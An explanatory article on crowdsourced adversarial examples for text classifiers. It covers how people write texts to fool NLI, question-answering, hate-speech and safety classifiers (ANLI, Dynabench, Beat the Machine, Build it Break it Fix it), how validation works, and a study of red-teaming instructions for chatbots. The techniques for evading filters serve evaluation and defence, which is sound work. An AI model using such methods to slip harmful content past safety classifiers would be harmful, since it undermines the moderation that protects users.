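# Crowdsourced adversarial examples for text classifiers and their transfer to other modalities

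## What crowdsourced adversarial examples are and how they are collected

A crowdsourced adversarial example is a text written by an ordinary person, usually for pay, that a language model gets wrong but other people get right. Researchers collect these texts to learn where a model fails, to build harder tests, and to train new models that they hope will not make the same mistakes.

Most of the models concerned are text classifiers, which take a text as input and return one label from a fixed list, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". The classifier computes a number for each label, commonly read as the model's confidence, and a simple rule turns these numbers into a decision. With three labels, the rule usually picks the one with the highest number, while with two the operator often sets a threshold. For example, a comment filter might remove everything that scores above 0.8 for hatefulness.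 Somebody who wants to get an insult past this filter only needs to word it so that it scores slightly below 0.8, which can still be a high score for hatefulness.

### Why the image definition does not fit text

The term "adversarial example" became familiar through research on image classifiers, where it has a narrow meaning. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is a second image, x + δ, that it labels wrongly even though the change δ is too small for a viewer to notice. In practice, researchers require the size of δ to stay below a limit ε. Because the two images look the same, they have the same correct label, so researchers don't need to ask a person to label the second one.

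A pixel can be darkened very slightly, but the smallest possible edit to text changes a whole character, which a reader can see. Small edits can also change the right answer. Deleting "not" from "the soup was not cold" reverses the meaning but leaves most of the letters unchanged. The standard of comparison for text therefore has to be human judgement rather than the size of the change. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes writers as trying to produce examples "that a target model will misclassify, but that another person will not". The target model is the one the writers are trying to fool, and the other person must reach a judgement independently of the writer.

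Automated attacks on text resemble adversarial attacks on images more closely than crowdsourced ones do. A typical program starts from a sentence that the model labels correctly, replaces words with near-synonyms or alters single characters, and keeps the edits that push the model towards a wrong label. Kiela and colleagues cite attacks of this kind that succeeded by changing only one character. Programs can produce such examples in bulk, but they rely on the assumption that each edit preserves the meaning, and they can only produce variations of the original sentence.

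People who write adversarial examples from scratch don't have to stay close to an existing sentence. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gives a hypothetical restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and complains that it "stinks" to have to wait for another visit. Readers would recognise this as praise, but a model could associate the most conspicuous words with bad reviews. A program that swaps synonyms in an ordinary favourable review would be unlikely to produce such an example.

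Some tasks mix the two approaches. In the later rounds of the hate-speech project that Kiela and colleagues describe, writers changed about half of the entries just enough to reverse the correct label. This reverses the definition used for images, because people notice the small change and the model errs if it keeps its old answer.

### One collection cycle

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure step by step. Its dataset, ANLI, covers natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a passage supports a second statement (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The second statement is called the hypothesis. The writers were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

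A writer receives a passage and a target label. The instructions avoid the labels' technical names and ask for a statement that is "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. The writer composes a hypothesis to fit the label, and the model classifies it. The screen then shows the probability the model assigned to each label, so the writer can see whether the attempt came close. If the model predicted the target label, the attempt has failed and the writer tries again with the same passage, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model predicted another label, the writer stops and adds a short note on what may have caused the error.

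One first-round passage describes Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican journalist who was editorial director of the newspaper *El Mañana*, and mentions the media outlets he worked for before his assassination. The target label was entailment, and the writer submitted "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The model labelled it neutral. To a human reader, the passage supports the statement, because an assassination requires an assassin and "laid waste to" can only mean "killed" here, although people normally use the phrase about cities or countries. The writer's note suggested that the system had not recognised the idiom. That is a reasonable guess, but the wrong label cannot confirm it, because the model could equally have failed to infer that an assassination involves a second person.

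When the writer and the model disagree, the writer could be wrong, so other workers, called validators, label the example themselves. In ANLI, two validators had to agree with the writer. If they split, a third cast the deciding vote, and the researchers discarded the example if the writer's label still lacked support. Both validators of the García item chose entailment. An item from the second round needed the third vote. Its passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, and its hypothesis is that they are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The writer intended a contradiction. One validator agreed, one thought the passage left the question open, and the third agreed with the writer.

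Writers received a standard rate, plus a bonus for each model error that validators confirmed. Without the confirmation requirement, writers could have earned the bonus by submitting sentences with the wrong label.

After collecting enough examples, the researchers train a new model on them and the older data, and writers then try to fool the new model. Each cycle of writing, validating and retraining is called a round, and ANLI has three. From the second round on, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of the target model and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not specialise in the quirks of a single version. They also reserved some writers for the test set, which prevents a model from scoring well merely by learning the habits of the people who wrote its training data.

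In adversarial collection, writers see the target model's answers and earn rewards for its errors. The collection is dynamic if the researchers retrain the target model after each round and static if they don't. In standard collection, writers produce data for the same task without seeing any model. Researchers usually measure a campaign's success by its fooling rate, the share of submitted inputs that the target model got wrong. A validated fooling rate counts only the errors that validators confirmed. Kiela and colleagues caution against comparing these rates across tasks because the interfaces and target models differ.

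### The main tasks

NLI suits the method because the label depends only on the passage and the hypothesis, so a validator can check it by reading a few sentences. The second common task is question answering. In Dynabench's version, the writer reads a Wikipedia passage, writes a question and marks the words in the passage that answer it. The model must pick out an answer from the same passage. This is not strictly classification, so the interface measures the word overlap between the two answers and counts the model as fooled if the overlap is low enough.

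Offensive-language detection differs in having adversaries outside the laboratory, since people who post abuse have their own reasons to get past a filter. The writer submits a statement and labels it as hateful or not, and the model can fail by passing abuse or by flagging something harmless. Earlier work by Emily Dinan and colleagues, which Nie and colleagues cite as a model for their own, applied the approach to safety classifiers for dialogue. The hate-speech data on Dynabench is crowdsourced only in a loose sense, because Kiela and colleagues considered online hate too complex for untrained workers and instead hired and trained a small group of analysts. Results from that project are therefore weaker evidence of what an untrained crowd can do than results from ANLI. Sentiment analysis, the task in the taco review example, means classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral.

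All these tasks have answers that a second person can check quickly. Systems that write free text are harder to attack in this way, because there may be many acceptable outputs and no single label to compare them with. Kiela and colleagues suggest asking the writer whether an output is good enough, or recasting the task as multiple choice, but leave the problem open.

### Testing and training

The same examples can be used to test a model or to train it, but examples that are good for testing may be bad for training. A test example only has to expose an error that people confirm, whereas a training example has to help the model learn a rule that also holds for text nobody wrote to fool it. Suppose that writers discover that a model handles idioms badly, and they submit a thousand examples containing idioms, nearly all labelled "entailment". Testing the model on these examples would correctly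 show the weakness, but a model trained on them may learn to treat an idiom as a sign of entailment.

The more general problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Adversarial examples are unusual by design. Kiela and colleagues report that in an earlier question-answering study, Max Bartolo and colleagues' *Beat the AI* (2020), models trained only on adversarial questions did worse on ordinary ones, while models trained on a mixture did not. Kiela and colleagues consider a model in the loop obviously useful for evaluation but call its value for training "less clear". Nie and colleagues are more optimistic. When they replaced part of the standard NLI training data with the same amount of ANLI data, performance rose sharply on the adversarial tests and hardly changed on the older ones.

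Some data can also be useful for training but not for testing. The ANLI training set includes attempts that the model labelled correctly, which nobody validated, while the test sets contain only confirmed model errors. The first target model scores zero on the first test set because an item could enter the set only by fooling it. That score doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary text.

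### Dynabench

Until 2020, each research group built its own interface for this work. That September, Facebook AI (now Meta AI) and partners at several universities launched Dynabench, a shared, browser-based platform. It started with four English-language tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. The NLI task began with the three rounds of ANLI. The researchers who own a task choose the target models and can bring in paid workers or volunteers. Writers see the model's answer almost immediately and can open a display that estimates how much each word contributed to it. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model. *Dynatask* (2022) added a general framework that let outside researchers set up their own tasks.

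Facebook no longer runs Dynabench. A notice on Facebook Research's *Dynabench* code repository directs contributors to MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. MLCommons later placed Dynabench in one working group with DataPerf, a project on benchmarks for datasets. The group's undated web page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, sets a goal of three new Dynabench tasks a year and lists a sustainable funding model among the things the group still has to work out.

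It is uncertain how active the platform is in 2026. Meta AI's *DynaBench* page still invited visitors in July 2026 to create and validate examples, but that does not establish that anyone is running new rounds. The software has also been used for purposes other than fooling models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, used it to collect data from participants who judged the urgency of medical scenarios, some of them with a chatbot's help. Dynabench's design remains a standard point of reference. *DeepFact* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for the factual accuracy of research agents, names Dynabench and ANLI as examples of tests that grow through adversarial rounds.

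### Three meanings of transfer to other modalities

Dynabench began with only text, and Meta AI said at the launch that it hoped to add other modalities (forms of data such as images or speech). "Transfer" of the approach to these modalities can mean three things.

The collection method transfers if people can use the same procedure to find errors in a model that works with images or sound. This has already happened, for example in *WorldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about images. Annotators write a question about a picture, run it on four models and may keep it only if at least one leading model answers incorrectly. They have a language model to help with the wording, but the central step is still an immediate check against a live model, as it was in ANLI.

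Attack transfer is a property of individual examples. An attack transfers if an input that fools a model in one modality also fools that model, or another, when the same content is presented in a second modality. One could test this on the García item by reading the passage and hypothesis aloud to a system that accepts speech and checking whether it still answers "neutral". If the system transcribes the recording and passes the transcript to the original text classifier, the error will recur whenever the transcription is accurate, so the result is close to trivial. A model that processes the audio directly would provide a more informative test. *WorldBench* provides no evidence about attack transfer, because its annotators write new questions about new pictures instead of reusing attacks that had already worked on text.

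Defence transfer occurs when an intervention based on one modality, such as training on written adversarial examples, reduces a model's errors in another. Attack transfer does not guarantee it. A model could make the same mistake about "laid waste to" in writing and in speech, learn the idiom from written examples, and still make the mistake in speech. Measuring defence transfer therefore requires comparing the model's errors in the second modality before and after the intervention, on content absent from the training data.

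## Reports from collection campaigns: pay, feedback and repeated rounds

Nine years before Dynabench, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described in *Beat the Machine* (2011) a system that paid crowd workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. They tried it on two classifiers that help advertisers avoid unsuitable pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Workers submitted the addresses of existing pages instead of writing text, but the task otherwise resembled the later writing campaigns. The paper describes the designs that failed as well as the one that worked.

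### Paying for errors that random checks miss

The operator of such a classifier seldom learns about its mistakes. If a bank overlooks a fraudulent payment, the customer complains, but usually nobody reports a hateful page that a filter has passed. The operator therefore has to search for mistakes, and random checks find very few. Attenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels 95% of the pages in each class correctly, on a web where 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. A random sample of 20,000 pages will include about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier will miss about one of them. It will also wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages. To find the missed page, an inspector would have to read the roughly 19,000 pages that the classifier did not flag.

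Attenberg and colleagues wanted to find "unknown unknowns", pages that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. Operators usually look for errors by inspecting pages that score close to the decision threshold. This finds more errors, but the operators already knew that the classifier was unreliable there.

The first design paid workers 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had misclassified. Separately recruited judges decided what each page really contained, which took between a few minutes and a few hours. Until then, workers couldn't tell whether their approach was succeeding.

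The second design showed workers the classifier's verdict immediately and gave them provisional points, which became cash once a judge agreed that the verdict was wrong. Workers then looked for the easiest errors to find. Because almost all pages are harmless, these were mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, but the researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that it had missed. Some workers also cheated by submitting random URLs and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

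To deal with both problems, the researchers split the job into two tasks. In the first, workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed, and in the second, only for harmless pages that it flagged. In the first task, the system could instantly reject any page that the classifier clearly labelled as offensive, since the classifier had not missed it.

The last change tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was close to 100% confident in its wrong answer, and proportionately less if its confidence was lower, such as 75%. Workers also earned a small bonus for a page that the classifier labelled correctly but with only 60% confidence.

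Attenberg and colleagues compared this final design with a stratified sample, made by dividing the range of confidence scores into equal bands and drawing the same number of pages from each. For hate speech, inspectors found that the classifier had mislabeled 9% of the sampled pages, while it had mislabeled 27% of the pages workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and 25%. These percentages measure errors found per page judged, not per hour of work. Workers saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so their percentages leave out the pages they looked at and dropped.

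The severity of the errors is better evidence for the method. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier passed an offensive page with 100% confidence, whereas the errors from the stratified sample were mostly near the threshold. Sampling more of the uncertain pages would have raised the 9% and 16% but found even fewer confident errors.

Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the errors the workers found formed a pattern, by training a new model on them to tell missed pages from false alarms. The model did well on finds held back from training but poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on the stratified sample's errors did poorly on the workers' finds. They conclude that the workers had discovered whole areas in which the classifier failed. That is plausible, but the workers' finds would also have been easy to learn if a few workers had kept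 submitting similar pages.

Later projects took up the idea behind *Beat the Machine*. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, a program derives simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, and workers then write cases that contradict a rule, which gives them a specific weakness to target. CATS4ML, a challenge for image classifiers, was also based on *Beat the Machine*.

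### Retraining between rounds

*Beat the Machine* used static collection, but Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) made the process dynamic in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They built their target model on BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google, and trained it to recognise offensive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The instructions defined an offensive message as one that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance.

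Each worker could score up to five points and had two tries at each. The points didn't affect pay. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers trained a new classifier on the Wikipedia comments and all the attacks so far. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The scores fell because the classifier was retrained, not because the workers were getting tired or running out of ideas. Dinan and colleagues had both the original classifier and the newest one judge every message. The original classifier missed 74% of the messages in the first round, 76% in the second and 83% in the third, so the workers had not become worse at fooling it. The newest classifier missed only 32% of the second-round messages and 19% of the third-round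 ones.

The retrained classifiers may not have been better at telling offensive messages from harmless ones. On the Wikipedia comments, the original classifier caught 82% of the offensive comments, and 85% of the comments it flagged were offensive. The classifier that workers faced in the third round caught 85% of the offensive comments, but only 73% of those it flagged were offensive. Workers submitted only messages that they considered offensive, so a classifier that flagged more messages of every kind would be harder to fool.

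Dinan and colleagues also ran a standard collection for comparison, in which workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with the same instructions but no classifier to beat. The researchers trained a second series of models on these messages and scored all models by F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most of the offensive messages and rarely flags harmless ones. The scores below are for the final model of each series.

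| Test set | Original classifier | Trained on standard messages | Trained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The zero results from the design, like the first target model's zero in ANLI. Compared with training on the same number of standard messages, adversarial training helped a great deal against further attacks but lowered scores by about four points on each of the other tests. The harmless messages in the first two test sets came from friendly conversations between strangers, so they probably included few that an oversensitive classifier would wrongly flag.

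The retrained classifiers were still weak against messages that are offensive only in context. In a fourth round, workers saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive reply. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The workers' average score against the best of the retrained classifiers went back up to 2.89. According to an appendix, 77% of the messages in this round got past both classifiers. That is inconsistent with the average score, because at that rate a worker who played for all five points would average at least 3.8. Whichever figure is right, the classifier did worse than in the third round. A new model that received the earlier conversation as a separate input reached an F1 of 66.4 on these replies, compared with 59.0 for the same design without the conversation.

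### Four rounds with a trained team

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes the hate-speech project that later became part of Dynabench. The project paid its 20 writers £16 an hour, with no bonus for fooling the model. The first target model was trained on 11 public datasets with about 469,000 entries. The writers produced about 10,000 new entries per round, and their task changed each round.

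| Round | What the writers did | Fooling rate | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented entries freely | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | Worked from a list of 22 kinds of difficult content; half of all entries were small edits that reverse the label | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | Adapted hateful content found online; half edits | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
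| 4 | As in round 3, with a target group assigned to each writer; half edits | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the last two columns. The version in its table, given here, is the one that adds up to 54.7% in the first round.)

The rate fell most between the first and second rounds, when what it measured also changed. From the second round on, the published rates appear to include edits that the writers made offline, without seeing the model's answers. If so, about half of the entries in those rounds were not direct attempts to fool the target model. The same small team also became more practised, which pushed the rate up, so Vidgen and colleagues think that the falling rate understates how much the models improved.

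In the second round, some writers relied on templates, repeating one hostile sentence with a different group each time. They explained that they wanted to cover many groups and that a template let them exploit a weakness repeatedly. A model learns such a pattern easily, so the researchers banned templates. The researchers also found that a model scored much lower on entries by people whose work was absent from its training data. From then on, about half of each test set came from such writers.

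Testing all four target models on the same entries avoids the problems with the fooling rate. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries, was 60.9 for both of the first two models on the fourth round's test set, 74.8 for the third and 76.0 for the fourth. Nearly all of the improvement came with the third model, the first one trained on second-round data. A model trained only on the second round scored 74.9, compared with 52.4 for one trained only on the first round and 69.6 for one trained only on the fourth. This suggests that the content of the second round, with its list of difficult cases and its paired edits, mattered more than the number of rounds. The study did not test this directly, because it had no second round without the list or the edits.

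Vidgen and colleagues also tested their models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth, while the best of the other systems with published results had reached 77%. However, the list of difficult content in the second round covered weaknesses similar to those in HateCheck, so the test was not entirely independent of the training data. The researchers acknowledge this and found 21 near-identical entries.

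### Why ANLI's falling fooling rate is hard to interpret

ANLI's Mechanical Turk writers were closer to an open crowd. In the table, "before" is the target model's accuracy on the test set from its own round, and "after" is the accuracy of the same type of model trained with that round's examples added. Guessing would give 33%.

| Round | Target model | Limit on tries | Validated fooling rate | Mean tries | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
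|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on two standard NLI datasets | 5 | 18.33% | 3.4 | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on standard and fact-checking data and round 1 | 10 | 8.07% | 6.4 | 19.3% | 44.3% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on all of the above and round 2 | 10 | 8.60% | 6.4 | 20.4% | 44.4% |

The validated fooling rate more than halved after the first round, which Nie and colleagues present as progress in the models. They add that the comparison assumes equally good writers and equally difficult passages. But several things changed at once. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, replaced BERT. The training data grew to include fact-checking examples and the first round's attacks. Writers faced a model picked at random from a set instead of a single model, and their pay went up as the task became harder.

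The limit on tries also doubled, from five to ten, which can lower the fooling rate even if the model stays the same. A writer stuck on a difficult passage had to stop after five failures under the old limit, but could add five more to the total under the new one. The higher limit can also raise the average number of tries.

The first two rounds used short extracts from Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction, how-to guides and transcripts of court hearings and debates. This change explains why the overall rate rose slightly, from 8.07% to 8.60%. On the Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell again, to 6.92%, and writers needed 7.4 tries on average, so the model had improved slightly on familiar material.

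Other scores from Nie and colleagues help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the training. RoBERTa, trained on the two standard datasets and no adversarial examples, answered 47.6% of the first test set correctly, more than BERT did after training on the first round's attacks. Part of RoBERTa's advantage comes from the test set, which consists of BERT's errors, since a different model needn't share them. Adding fact-checking data raised RoBERTa's score to 54.0%, and then adding the first round's attacks raised it to 68.7%. Both the change of model and the training seem to have made a difference, but the fooling rates cannot show how large each effect was. To measure this, the researchers would have had to give the same writers, under the same rules, one model trained on the attacks and another trained without them.

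The "after" column is also hard to interpret, because a model that never saw the passages scored nearly as well on the second and third test sets. Nie and colleagues trained this version of RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, which makes the task impossible to do properly. It scored 46.3% on the second test set and 42.8% on the third, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for the full model trained on all the data. For these two rounds, most of the gain from training could therefore come from habits in how writers phrase their hypotheses, such as using more negation in contradictions. Nie and colleagues rejected poor training data as an explanation, because RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on one of the standard datasets. They concluded that the test items were extremely difficult. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the model learned to use the passages in the items it got right.

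The models did not depend heavily on the habits of individual writers. The full RoBERTa model scored 49.7% on items by people who had contributed nothing to the training set, compared with 53.7% on all the test items. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible. It is smaller than the drop that Vidgen and colleagues describe, possibly because Vidgen's team was much smaller.

All these figures depend on the validators. In the second and third rounds, they confirmed only about half of the apparent errors.

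### Scores on ANLI since its release

ANLI remained difficult for longer than many tests of its time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and smaller versions of it on ANLI, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training. All the smaller versions scored at chance level. On the third round, the full-size GPT-3 closed almost half of the gap between chance and the best result at the time.

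Four years later, *Lost in Inference* (2024) compared large language models on several NLI datasets. None of the models, including the largest, exceeded 70% on ANLI, and they scored substantially higher on the other datasets. Models from 2025 and 2026 are considerably stronger, so 70% should not be read as a current limit.

Researchers still choose ANLI when they want difficult material. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses the third round to study how best to fit worked examples into a limited prompt length. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) examines how much performance drops when a system works from a graph of short statements instead of the full text. The drop was 1.9 points on a dataset of image captions and 14 points on ANLI, whose hypotheses often depend on a date, a number or a subordinate clause that the graph leaves out. ANLI's writers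 were trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa, but the details they relied on were also difficult for a very different kind of system.

### Showing writers what drove the answer

In most of these campaigns, writers saw the model's answer and perhaps its confidence. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) gave its writers considerably more information. They were enthusiasts of Quizbowl, an American trivia competition in which a moderator reads a paragraph of clues, from hardest to easiest, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. A computer can play this as a classification task in which every possible answer is a label, and the study's neural model had about 25,000 labels.

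As the writer typed a question, the screen listed the model's five best guesses and marked the point at which the first guess became correct. It also highlighted the words that contributed most to the answer. For the neural model, the program estimated a word's importance as ∂f/∂v · v, where f is the model's score for its prediction and v is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. This approximates how much the score would fall if the word were missing. The other target was a search system that looks for matching text in earlier questions, so the screen highlighted the matching words.

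Wallace and colleagues describe how an author revises a question whose answer is the composer Brahms. The first clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answers correctly at once. The author realises that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms and instead describes him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The model now answers "Chopin". A later clue mentions the "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", which lets the model identify Brahms again until the author puts the title into German.

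The 115 participants wrote 1,213 questions. They competed for prizes and could submit questions that had failed to fool the model. The researchers then tested whether the questions had become harder for people, which is a stricter check than asking a validator to confirm the answer. Experienced players heard 60 of the new questions mixed with 60 from a high-school championship. They answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the championship ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also interrupted earlier on the new questions.

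Computers did much worse. One neural model, which no question writer had targeted, fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on questions written against the search system. The search system was largely unaffected by questions written against a neural model. In live play, a system that had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions lost 300 to 30 to a comparable team on adversarial ones. This was a single match of 40 questions, but the offline tests point the same way.

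The effect of the highlighting is uncertain because no group of authors worked without it. In one editing record, an author removed the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" from a question on conic sections, and the search system then answered "sphere". In another, an author rewrote the highlighted words at every step but never fooled the neural model and gave up. In interviews, several authors said that the interface was most useful for revealing clues that earlier questions had used many times. The model's early correct guess might have shown them this even without highlighting.

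### The wording of the instructions

Instructions differ between campaigns as much as screens do, and Vidgen and colleagues rewrote theirs between rounds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined how much the wording matters in red-teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find harmful behaviour. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and the rest on automated attackers. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others defined one risk in detail.

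The researchers then ran an experiment in which a language model replaced the human attackers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with people and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The attacking model produced 100 prompts from each version. A program refined these prompts and tried them on five chatbots, and another model judged whether the replies were harmful.

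| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the feature in the first row, and the pattern depended on the type of harm. More detail steadily reduced success for physical harm, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. The other rows compare features that the instructions happened to have. Examples and definitions were fixed within each of the five original sets, so a difference between "with" and "without" could come from anything else that differs between those few texts.

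The study doesn't measure what people would submit. A language model may follow an example closely where a person would look for something new. The targets were also chatbots that can refuse a request, not classifiers that return a label. For human campaigns, the findings support publishing the instructions along with the fooling rate, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, and testing different versions of the instructions with people.

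The simulations also did not cover pay, which varied widely among the human campaigns. Attenberg and colleagues scaled the bonus to the classifier's confidence, and Nie and colleagues paid for confirmed errors. Dinan and colleagues awarded points without cash value, Vidgen and colleagues paid by the hour, and Wallace and colleagues offered prizes. None ran the same task under two pay schemes at the same time. *Beat the Machine* comes closest, since its designers changed the bonus after seeing how workers responded to earlier versions, but they published error rates only for the final design.

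## Checks on the examples: wrong labels, unfair selection and careless work

If a campaign keeps only the texts on which the writer and the target model disagree, it collects the writers' mistakes along with the model's. Careful writers reduce this problem but cannot remove it, and it grows as the target model improves.

### Why selecting model errors also selects label errors

Take a two-label task, such as deciding whether a comment is hateful. Suppose that writers give the wrong label to a share w of their texts, that the model mislabels a share e of the same texts, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The writer and the model disagree if only the model is wrong, which happens in e(1 − w) of cases, or if only the writer is wrong, which happens in w(1 − e). If both are wrong, they choose the same label and the text looks like a failed attempt. The mislabelled share of apparent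 model errors is therefore

w(1 − e) / [e(1 − w) + w(1 − e)]

For example, writers who are wrong 3% of the time will mislabel 300 of 10,000 texts. A model with a 1% error rate will label 297 of those 300 correctly, and these correct answers will look like model errors. Only 97 of the apparent errors will be real. The table gives the result for other models, with w fixed at 3%. The last column assumes that three validators then vote on each apparent error and that each of them is wrong 10% of the time, independently of everybody else.

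| Model error rate (e) | Mislabelled share of apparent errors | Mislabelled share after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 37% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 75% | 8% |

The rate e applies to the texts that writers submit, not to ordinary text. Harder texts raise e, which lowers the mislabelled share, but writers also make more mistakes on them.

The writer's and the model's mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a confusing sentence can mislead both. If both are wrong on a share c of the texts, the mislabelled share becomes (w − c) / (e + w − 2c). With w at 3%, e at 1% and c at 0.5%, it rises from 75% to 83%. If the model makes more mistakes than the writers do, overlap lowers the share instead. Validators who repeat the writer's mistake are a bigger problem, because the figures in the last column depend on that not happening.

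The formula also implies that confident errors, for which *Beat the Machine* paid its largest bonus, need the most thorough checking. If a classifier is right in 99% of the cases where it is 99% confident, then e is 1% for those cases, and most of the apparent errors among them will be mistakes by the submitter.

### ANLI's unconfirmed errors

ANLI allows a comparison between the errors that writers seemed to find and the errors that validators confirmed.

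| Round | Apparent model errors | Confirmed model errors | Share of apparent errors not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 51% |

The two rates can be compared only if they are shares of the same total, which they appear to be. Nie and colleagues describe roughly one in five first-round examples as confirmed errors, which fits 18.33% of all the examples writers submitted. However, one sentence in the paper could mean that the confirmed rate covers only validated examples.

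If every unconfirmed error was a writer's mistake, the two-label formula implies that writers mislabelled about 14% of their hypotheses in the first round and 9% in the second, while the model's own error rate fell from about 21% to 9%. Writers would have become more accurate, but a larger share of the model errors they reported would have been false, because the model improved faster than they did. ANLI has three labels, so these figures are only approximate.

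Writers' mistakes probably don't explain every unconfirmed example. Validators can carelessly reject a correct label, and some hypotheses have more than one reasonable label. With three labels, the writer and the model can also choose different wrong ones, in which case the model has made a real error but the example isn't counted as confirmed.

Nie and colleagues kept some examples that failed validation. If two validators agreed on a different label from the writer's, the example could enter the training set but not the test set. They discarded an example only if the validators reached no agreement. They report that validators agreed with writers 84–86% of the time, about as often as in standard NLI datasets. That figure probably covers only the examples that passed, because it is too high for a set in which half the labels did not get enough votes.

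Some doubtful labels remained after validation. A linguist examined 500 examples from each round's development set (a separate set of confirmed errors used for tuning models) and considered 3–4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

### Three validation protocols

ANLI's validators voted on every apparent model error and on nothing else.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) judged each worker by a sample of their questions in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, which compared questions that workers wrote to fool a model with questions that other workers wrote without a model. After each batch, a separate group checked about 20% of the questions to see whether the passage answered them and whether the writer had marked the right answer. If at least 20% of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the researchers threw out all of that writer's work. They also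 inspected a small number of questions themselves. The project, including pilot studies, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used the strictest protocol. The study compared standard, static and dynamic collection over 20 rounds of NLI writing. At least three validators labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. If the first three agreed, the study kept the hypothesis. Otherwise two more people labelled it, and the study kept it only if four of the five agreed. Validators could also flag a hypothesis as "bad", for instance because it was spam or very ungrammatical, and the study removed any hypothesis with more than one flag.

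| | ANLI | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items checked | All apparent model errors | About 20% of all questions | All items, including standard ones |
| Rule | Two votes for the writer's label, from two or three validators | All of a writer's work goes if at least 20% of the checked part is faulty | Three of three agree, or four of five |
| Judgements per 100 submitted items | 59–89 in round 1, 33–50 in round 2 | About 20, if one person checks each question | 300–500 |

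The number of judgements depends on the rules and, for ANLI, also on the rate of apparent errors. As the model improves, ANLI's method needs fewer judgements per submitted item because there are fewer apparent errors to check, but each confirmed error takes longer to obtain. Nie and colleagues report that the average time rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second.

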